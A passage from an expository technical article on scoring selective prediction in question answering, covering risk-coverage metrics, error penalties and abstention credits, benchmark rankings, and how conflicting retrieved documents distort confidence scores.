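Reader C is more accurate and orders its answers better, but it ranks lower on AURC because its most confident answer is wrong. That ranking is reasonable if the system will answer only the one or two questions it is most confident about. But Reader C has the lower error rate at every coverage level of 50% or more.

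The weighting also affects training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns AURC into a reward for language models. The reward or penalty for each answer grows with its confidence rank, so a very confident correct answer mislabelled as incorrect would receive one of the largest penalties.

AURC also gives every level of coverage the same weight. Few people would deploy a search assistant that answers only 10% of questions, but that level counts as much as 90%. If the example reader had to answer at least 60% of questions, the average would be 0.388, and regrading the third answer would lower it by a third rather than by half. The choice of range can change the result of a comparison. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, compared two signals for spotting wrong answers in eight combinations of model and benchmark.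 One signal did better in all eight by ROC-AUC, but in six or seven by area under the coverage curve, depending on a range of coverage that the original study had not stated.

Papers also differ in how they calculate AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines, measures the area from the first point to full coverage and divides by the width of that range. For the ten questions, this gives 0.275 rather than 0.272. Without the division, it gives 0.247. The differences shrink as the test set grows, but many conflict benchmarks are small, and readers cannot compare AURC values across papers without knowing the formula each one used.

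### Three proposed corrections

Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC to address the mixing problem. It subtracts the AURC of the best possible order from the observed one, which in the example gives 0.272 − 0.177 = 0.095. They also approximated the best AURC as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate. The approximation was accurate to four decimal places on their 10,000 images, but for the example's ten questions it gives 0.153 instead of 0.177.

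Subtracting the best value does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Random scores are equally useless whatever the accuracy, but their expected excess is 0.323 for a reader that gets five of ten answers wrong and 0.09 for one that gets one wrong. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide the excess by the expected excess of a random order. Their normalised AURC is 0 for perfect ordering and averages 1 for random ordering, whatever the accuracy.

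Traub and colleagues changed the risk itself. Their generalised risk divides the number of wrong answers shown by all questions, including the declined ones, so that an early error no longer has a tiny denominator. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is the chance that a question receives a wrong answer that the threshold fails to catch, averaged over all levels of coverage. With a for accuracy, it has a simple formula:

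AUGRC = (1 − ROC-AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For the example, this gives 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.165. Averaging the ten generalised risks directly gives 0.19, but this gap also closes in large test sets. AUGRC always improves when accuracy or ROC-AUC improves and the other stays the same. It also ranks Reader C ahead of Reader D, at 0.115 against 0.180. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

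None of the corrections makes the disputed third label harmless:

| Measure | Third answer wrong | Third answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| AURC | 0.272 | 0.129 |
| Excess AURC | 0.095 | 0.017 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.294 | 0.058 |
| AUGRC | 0.165 | 0.090 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Excess AURC and normalised AURC fall by about 80%, more than AURC itself, because they keep only the part that depends on ordering, and the third answer was the main flaw in that ordering. AUGRC changes least of the four areas, but still falls by 45%. Generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so it is always small when coverage is low. A developer who plans to answer only the surest fifth of questions would therefore learn little from AUGRC and should look at that part of the risk-coverage curve instead.

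### Ties and small samples

Language models often state their confidence in round numbers, which produces ties. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for its confidence on multiple-choice questions and got a median of 0.9. Suppose the third, fourth and fifth answers in the example all have a score of 0.8. Their order is then arbitrary, and AURC can range from 0.214 to 0.272 depending on the error's position among them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties by taking the expected risk under a random order within the tied group, which here gives 0.242. The result no longer depends on the order of the questions in the file, but the curve still includes points the reader cannot reach. No threshold can release the third answer and hold back the fifth, so this reader can operate at 20% or 50% coverage but not between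 them.

Error bars are widest at the left of the curve, where few answers remain. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still have a given small probability of producing so few errors. For one error in five answers, the 95% upper bound is 66%, so the example's "80% accuracy" is compatible with a reader that is wrong most of the time. For 20 errors in 100 answers, the same observed rate, the bound falls to about 28%. The 115 debated questions in CONFLICTS yield 23 answers at 20% coverage, and even if all 23 were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 12%.

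These bounds hold for a threshold fixed in advance. Picking the best-looking point on the curve and then reporting it makes the result too optimistic. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds their algorithm tries. They set thresholds on about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on another 5,000, with error targets from 1% to 6%. The test error stayed below the guaranteed bound each time, and at the 1% target the system still classified 78.6% of the images. But the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Ortiz's model answered 63.7% of questions at about 9% error, but when it was given fewer video frames, the same threshold let it answer only 53.7%.

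### Readers that only answer or decline

Many readers give no confidence score and either answer or write "I don't know". Each of these readers has only one coverage and one selective risk, which make a single point, so there is no area under a curve to compute. Reader B, the hypothetical reader that declined 35 of 100 questions and got five wrong, has 65% coverage and a selective risk of 5 ÷ 65, or 7.7%.

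Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a reader of this kind, an agent built on GPT-5.4 that could call a claim confirmed, refuted or uncertain. It answered 89 of 95 claims with 97.8% accuracy, which Yang presents as a useful trade-off between coverage and reliability. But the six abstentions did not reduce errors on this small test. The agent got two answers wrong, as did the same model with ordinary web search, which answered all 95 claims.

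Yang's agent attached confidence scores to its verdicts, so Yang could also compute an AURC, but first had to decide how to grade "uncertain" and counted every such verdict as an error. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* instead grades abstentions against each question's label. Declining counts as correct when the evidence is missing or misleading, and a confident abstention then improves the area. If the third response in the ten-question example had been "I don't know", the AURC would be 0.272 under Yang's rule and, if the question were labelled "abstain", 0.129 under the other. Both rules differ from the original definition, in which the reader answers every question and only the confidence threshold determines which answers are withheld. Areas computed under different rules are not comparable, even when papers use the same name for them.

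Ortiz avoided part of this problem by applying a threshold to the model's confidence and ignoring any stated abstention. Responses without a usable answer still counted as abstentions at every threshold, so the highest coverage he reports is 98.7%.

A single point can still be compared fairly with a curve at the same coverage. Reader A, which answered all 100 questions and got 40 wrong, looks far worse than Reader B. If Reader A also gave confidence scores, a threshold could cut its coverage to 65%. If those scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the remaining 65 answers would include all 60 right ones and five errors, the same result as Reader B's. If the ranking were random, they would include about 26 errors.

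## Setting the penalty for errors and the credit for abstaining

A risk-coverage curve shows the results of every threshold but not which threshold to use. The choice depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. Evaluators usually express this by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty.

### When an answer is worth the risk

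If a reader's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 in work on recognition systems that may reject an input. The table gives the threshold for four penalties and applies each penalty to Readers A and B. Both readers got 60 of 100 questions right, but A made 40 errors and B made five. In the last column, B guesses on the 35 questions it declined and gets one in five right.

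| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Reader A | Reader B | Reader B, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | 0.15 | −2.30 |

Guesses that are right one time in five score better on average than abstaining only if the error penalty L is below 0.25. The Lamar answer, with a confidence score of 0.6, has an expected score of 0.2 at L = 1 and −0.6 at L = 3, so the reader should give the date in the first case and abstain in the second.

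The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose a reader gives many answers a score of 0.9 but only 70% of them are right. At L = 3, it would release them all and lose an average of 0.2 points per answer.

A benchmark can also score errors as 0 and give abstentions a credit t. If t = L ÷ (1 + L), the best decisions are the same as with an error penalty of L. For example, a credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3. With this method, Reader A scores 0.60 whatever the credit, and Reader B scores 0.60 + 0.35t.

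### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy is the case L = 0. The threshold is then zero, which is why Reader B could raise its accuracy by guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that scoring models on accuracy helps explain why they still state falsehoods confidently. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, so a method that replaces errors with abstentions looks worse if it also loses a few right answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a response with factual errors can get 5 or 6 points out of 10, while "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4.

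They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 1 reverses the order.

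### Stating the penalty in the question

Tests have traditionally applied penalties only at scoring, without telling the model about them. A model that declines when unsure may then score below one that guesses, simply because it was not told that wrong answers carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the prompt. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower in the ordinary test because it declined to answer, rather than because it lacked knowledge.

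In February 2026 they ran a larger experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the score without the method, then with it.

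| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

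The check lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points under ordinary accuracy scoring, but raised every score in the other three columns. The open rubric explains only part of this improvement. At L = 1 the check helped even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. For accuracy with the rule stated, Kalai and colleagues also changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Even without the check, all four models scored higher at L = 1 when the prompt stated the penalty.

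The models did much worse at higher penalties. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher, at 0. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too rarely.

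SimpleQA supplies no documents, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would react to a penalty when their sources disagree.

### Reacting to the penalty or to the wording

A model that abstains more after reading about a penalty may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Kalai and colleagues' wording and an abstention credit of 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. Abstention rose to 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

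The size of the credit had little effect. With the extra line, raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although Chow's rule requires abstention to rise or stay level.

The models might have failed because they could not estimate their own chance of being right. To test this, Moon also gave them a candidate answer and its chance of being right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Poor estimates of their own accuracy are therefore probably not the whole explanation, though the result is harder to interpret because some models partly relied on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated chance.

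These were small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. Still, a high abstention rate at one stated penalty is weak evidence that a model is adjusting to the penalty. A test needs at least two penalties, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The penalties can span a very wide range, and the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) include one of 100 points, for which the threshold is 99%.

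The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon used questions with known answers to convert each small model's judgement of its own answer into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage fell as intended, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this method scored clearly better than the prompt with the extra line, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on a less familiar set, the system scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by abstaining every time.

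Some prompts combine a penalty with a credit. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −L and an abstention t, the threshold becomes (L + t) ÷ (1 + L). In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) announced a penalty of 1 and a credit of 0.4, for a threshold of 0.7. Their prompt also asked for a confidence score and included principles about truthfulness and evidence. Of these elements, the credit for abstaining had the strongest influence on whether models answered.

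Zong and colleagues also made the models guess after each abstention, which shows whether the withheld answers would have been right. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right. But 64.5% of the answers it gave were correct, which is below the 70% threshold. Under the announced payoffs it earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

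### One penalty in a public ranking

Benchmarks that penalize errors usually fix a single value of L. In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues introduced effective reliability, a score of this type for models that answer questions about images. An abstention earns 0, a wrong answer loses a chosen penalty, and a correct answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how many human annotators gave the same answer.

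The best-known current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis designed to penalize wrong guesses relative to abstentions. Models answer factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields without documents or search tools. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining on everything scores 0.

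When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. On the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

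We can work out from the published figures how two of these models would score under other penalties if their answers stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a score of 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its published hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
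| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at abstaining when it can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher only when the error penalty L is below about 0.54. Artificial Analysis chose L = 1, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead, but a user who can easily check answers might prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

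The hallucination rate is less suitable as a score on its own. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right, so a model can get a low rate by refusing nearly everything. In the older version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the two measures in its general Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. This combination has no fixed threshold, because the effect of one more guess on the hallucination rate depends on how many questions the model already gets right.

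### Scoring the probabilities behind an answer

The scores above depend only on whether the model was right, was wrong or abstained. The Distributional Correctness Score, which Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes, uses the probability that a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know":

score = (probability of the right option − total probability of the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

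Burns compares two models that have the same accuracy, each putting 40% probability on the right option. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Multiplying the probability of the wrong options by L gives a confident guesser the same threshold as Chow's rule.

Burns tested six older models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, all six models had negative scores. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test where its accuracy was 67.8%.

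One weakness of the score for conflicting documents is that it can reward exaggeration. Burns accepts this, describing the score as "intentionally not a proper scoring rule", which means that honest probabilities need not earn the best expected score. Suppose a reader believes that one date has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. Its expected score is 0.04 if it reports those probabilities, but 0.20 if it puts 100% on the first date.

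The score is also the same for a reader that has narrowed the answer to two dates and one that has no idea. A reader that gives each date 50% scores 0, as does one that puts 100% on "I don't know", though the first could tell the user something useful. The more recent Decision Score (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives right answers between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on confidence. It counts only confidence in the top answer, so it gives no separate credit for a good second candidate either.

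### What a two-sided answer should earn

Chow's rule can be extended to cover this case by adding a credit b for a two-sided answer that includes the truth. Suppose two pages give different dates and one of them is certainly right. If the more likely date has probability p, the three possible responses have these expected scores:

- one date: p(1 + L) − L
- both dates: b
- abstaining: 0

Giving one date is better than giving both only when

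p > (b + L) ÷ (1 + L)

For b = 0.5 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.875. A reader that is 80% sure of one date passes Chow's threshold of 0.75, but giving that date earns only 0.2 points on average, while giving both earns 0.5. A reader that is 60% sure would have to abstain if it could give only one date, but it can also earn 0.5 by giving both.

If the credit b for a two-sided answer is positive and one of the sides is certainly true, listing both always scores higher than abstaining. A benchmark that labels such questions "abstain" therefore treats a two-sided answer as worth zero or less.

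A value of 0.5 makes sense only if the user can check the dates or benefits from knowing about the dispute. If the user instead picks one of the two dates at random and is right half the time, the response is worth (1 − L) ÷ 2 on average, or −1 at L = 3. For software that needs a single date, b may be zero.

The dispute over how to label the debated questions in CONFLICTS is also about the value of b. The original labels in effect set b = 1 for a fair summary of both sides, while Li and colleagues' relabelling sets b = −L if errors are penalized.

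### When both sides may be wrong

Sometimes neither source is right, as with the questions that Liu and colleagues excluded from their experiments. Let q be the probability that the truth is among the listed sides, and suppose that a two-sided answer without the truth costs the full penalty L. Its expected score is then

q(b + L) − L

Suppose a response that gives both sources' answers earns b if either is right and loses L if both are wrong, while abstaining scores zero. Giving both answers then beats abstaining only when q, the probability that at least one source is right, exceeds L ÷ (b + L). For b = 0.5, q must exceed 0.67 at L = 1, 0.86 at L = 3 and 0.95 at L = 9. So when the penalty is high, even a small chance that both sources are wrong can make abstaining better than giving both answers.

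Giving one date now has a higher expected score than giving both when p > q(b + L) ÷ (1 + L), so the earlier threshold of 0.875 is multiplied by q. The table shows examples for b = 0.5 and L = 3.

| First date right | Second date right | Neither right | Score for one date | Score for both | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 | One date |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | −0.60 | 0.50 | Both |
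| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 | One date |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.60 | 0.15 | Both |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | −1.00 | −0.20 | Abstain |

In the third row, an 80% chance is enough to justify giving a single date, because the second date is unlikely to be correct and mentioning it would add little. A single date would not be justified if the second date accounted for the whole remaining 20%.

The full penalty may be too harsh when the response has warned the user that the sources differ. If an error after such a warning loses 1 point and a confident, wrong single answer still loses 3, a two-sided answer beats abstaining once q exceeds 0.67 instead of 0.86.

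A fixed b also encourages long lists. Suppose the three dates in the Lamar results have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being correct. Listing the first two earns 0.15 on average, but listing all three earns 0.5, although the third date is very likely wrong. To prevent this, the credit has to fall as the list gets longer.

### When nobody knows the stakes

All these scores require someone to choose L, and the right value is rarely known. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a test that doesn't mention one is closer to ordinary use. The harm from an error also varies from question to question. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry. Two-sided answers add a second unknown, b.

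Their reply is to evaluate models over a range of penalties, and Burns suggests the same. This often makes the exact penalty unimportant, although it doesn't identify the right one. Reader B scores at least as well as Reader A at every L. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a developer needs to decide only whether the penalty for a wrong answer should be more than about half the credit for a right one. The same approach works for b. In the fourth row of the table above, listing both dates scores higher than abstaining whenever b exceeds one third.

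An average over the range is less informative than the separate scores, partly because large penalties dominate it. Reader A's scores at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9 average −0.70, almost entirely because of the −3.00 at L = 9. With the equivalent abstention credits, Reader A scores 0.60 every time and large penalties no longer dominate, but an average still depends on which credits the benchmark includes.

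A benchmark can cover the range of penalties by rescoring one set of responses or by asking every question again with each penalty stated. Rescoring requires no new runs and is enough to compare models whose behaviour won't change with the stakes. Asking again requires a new run for each penalty, but only this method shows whether a model adjusts. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment with four models. Developers can also use the penalty as a training reward, but Moon cites evidence that models trained this way can end up always abstaining.

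## Confidence scores and how conflict distorts them

Chow's rule depends on p, the chance that an answer is right, which a system has to estimate with a confidence score. Documents that contradict each other can make that score less accurate without lowering it.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from the observed rate of right answers. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

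ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between each score c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. The table compares three possible sets of scores for the earlier reader, which answered ten questions and got four of its five most confident answers right and one of the other five. Answers with the same score share a bin. The last column applies Chow's rule at L = 1, which releases only answers scored above 0.5.

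| Score for the top five | Score for the other five | ECE | Brier score | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the scores are too high by 0.1 in one bin and 0.4 in the other, for an average gap (ECE) of 0.25. The reader releases all ten answers, and its wrong answers cancel out its right ones. The second row has an ECE of 0, but no answer scores above 0.5, so the reader releases nothing. Only the third set of scores is useful, and the Brier score is the one metric that shows this.

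ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With ten bins of one answer each, the scores in the first row give an ECE of 0.41 instead of 0.25. Papers use different bins, so small differences between their ECE values mean little.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest confidence score is the likelihood of the answer, which is the product of the probabilities the language model gives its tokens. This score penalizes long answers and splits probability between different wordings of the same answer. If a model might write either "July 2, 2011" or "2 July 2011", each version has a lower likelihood than the model's total probability for that date.

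A second method asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and measures how well the answers agree. Suppose ten samples for the Lamar question give July 2, 2011 six times, June 17, 2003 three times and the end of the 2010s once. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two such scores. Repetition is the share of samples that match the model's top answer, here 0.6. Diversity is one minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples, here 0.7. Another popular measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures the spread across the groups. In its simplest form, it is 0.90 for this example, and would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

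The model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which takes only one response and works even when the provider hides token probabilities. In self-checking, the model is given its proposed answer and a list of possible answers, and judges whether the proposal is true. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "True". Some systems combine several signals in a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right.

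None of these scores directly measures whether the documents agree. *PassiveQA* (2026) computes a conflict score by representing each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures what the text is about, and averaging the dissimilarity over all pairs of passages. This score takes little compute to calculate, but it may measure differences in topic rather than disagreement. Two pages that give different dates for the same album use almost the same words, so their embeddings will be close together, while two compatible pages about different parts of Lamar's career may be further apart.

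An experiment in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The researchers took 5,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. The three types overlapped in the embeddings of a small standard model. Ye and colleagues then trained one encoder for topic and another for factual content. The resulting system detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3 on their own test set, compared with 71.2 for a prompted model. However, each contradiction in that set came from a single fact, and real web pages rarely contradict each other so neatly.

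### One spread, several causes

The six-three-one split in the Lamar samples does not show why the samples differ. There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Why the samples differ | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | An obscure fact with one right answer | Abstain or search |
| Several answers are right | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" | Give any one of them |
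| The question is ambiguous | "Where is the World Cup going to be?" could ask for the country or the cities | Ask which is meant, or answer each reading |
| The documents disagree | The release date of Lamar's first album | Report the disagreement, or abstain if only one value will do |

The first three causes come from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments used no documents. Retrieval adds the fourth. A system that abstains whenever its samples differ would handle the first case well, but it would withhold a correct answer in the second and useful information in the others.

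A model's answers can also stay the same when the documents disagree. A model that always takes its answer from the first page will give the same date ten times and appear certain. Comparing answers from different models may catch some of these cases. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of responses on which a model's own samples varied least. Among these responses, other models still disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. But if all the models take their answer from the first page and that page is wrong, they will agree on the same mistake.

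### An early test on ambiguous questions

In 2023, Cole and colleagues tested whether these scores still work when many questions are ambiguous. They used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that newer models have since overtaken, and gave it no documents. For each question, they took the model's top answer and ten random samples. On the ambiguous datasets, the examples in the prompt encouraged PaLM to write out an interpretation of an unclear question before answering it.

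The table compares clear questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with AmbigQA's mixture of clear and ambiguous ones. Coverage here is the largest share of questions a model can answer while getting 80% of those answers right.

| Score | Clear: ROC-AUC | Clear: ECE | Clear: coverage | Mixed: ROC-AUC | Mixed: ECE | Mixed: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
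| Repetition | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |
| Self-checking | 0.712 | 0.242 | 9.0% | – | – | – |

On clear questions, repetition was about as good as likelihood, and both were far better than self-checking. Cole and colleagues did not try self-checking on the ambiguous sets, partly because it had done so badly on the clear ones. They do not explain its failure in detail, but a likely reason is that repetition counts the model's answers, while self-checking relies on a separate judgement that draws on the same faulty knowledge and that PaLM had little training to make.

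On the mixed questions, repetition was clearly better than likelihood. Part of the gap may come from the written interpretations, which make some responses longer and therefore less likely. The advantage was larger for Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions. At 80% accuracy, it could answer 52.9% of the mixed questions using repetition but only 27.3% using likelihood. Repetition requires ten extra responses per question, though five give most of the benefit. ROC-AUC on the mixed questions was 0.769 with three responses, 0.801 with five and 0.821 with ten.

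These results show that repetition can predict errors on ambiguous questions, but not that it can detect ambiguity. An answer counted as right if it matched any interpretation of the question, even if the response never mentioned the others. Cole and colleagues tried to predict which questions were ambiguous by counting disagreements, checking whether the model had written an interpretation, and asking it directly. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. A system could use these scores to identify doubtful answers, but not to decide whether to abstain or ask the user what they meant.

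### Newer tests on ambiguous questions

Goloburda and colleagues separated the causes more carefully. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 confidence measures on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how well four of the measures ranked good responses above bad ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random. For vague questions, a response was good only if it asked for clarification.

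| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures did worse once the test included uncertainty from anything other than gaps in knowledge. Semantic density and stated confidence, the two best measures for questions with one right answer, declined the most when several answers were right. A developer who chose a measure based on its results on ordinary trivia would therefore probably choose badly for a search assistant.

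Goloburda and colleagues found that multiple correct answers and vague questions cause opposite failures. When several answers are right, a model may vary between them and look unsure even though every sample is correct. If the question is vague, the model may instead settle on one reading and repeat it with confidence. No single threshold can fix both, because the model should answer more often in the first case and less often in the second.

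Separate measures of ambiguity look more promising. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of uncertainty scores did not distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, but that adding an ambiguity classifier improved error prediction. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring how many plausible interpretations the question has, without looking at answers. This also avoids generating answers that the system may never show.

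Detection has also progressed since PaLM. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) divides the uncertainty among the parts of a question to show which words cause it. With Gemini models, its total uncertainty scores were consistently higher for AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than for its clear ones. But all of these methods are designed to detect ambiguity in the question, and the Lamar question is clear; only its search results conflict.

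### What added documents do to confidence

Retrieval can raise a model's measured confidence even when it finds nothing useful. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven measures on Llama 2 and Mistral, two older models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared answers given without a document, with a relevant document and with a deliberately irrelevant one. One measure, eccentricity, is lower when ten sampled answers are more similar, which is read as higher confidence. On PopQA questions, Mistral's eccentricity averaged 0.68 without a document, 0.04 with a relevant document and 0.03 with an irrelevant one.

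Soudani and colleagues set out five rules for a good uncertainty measure. For example, uncertainty should fall if the document supports the model's original answer, and rise if the model keeps its answer although the document contradicts it. In practice, uncertainty usually fell in both cases. Their correction adjusts the score according to how well the document supports the answer. On Natural Questions, it raised the ROC-AUC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76. But the share of cases that followed the rule about contradiction did not improve, going from 33.8% to 32.5%.

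The rules also assume that the documents are correct and do not contradict each other. They specify what should happen when a page disagrees with the model's memory, but not when two pages disagree.

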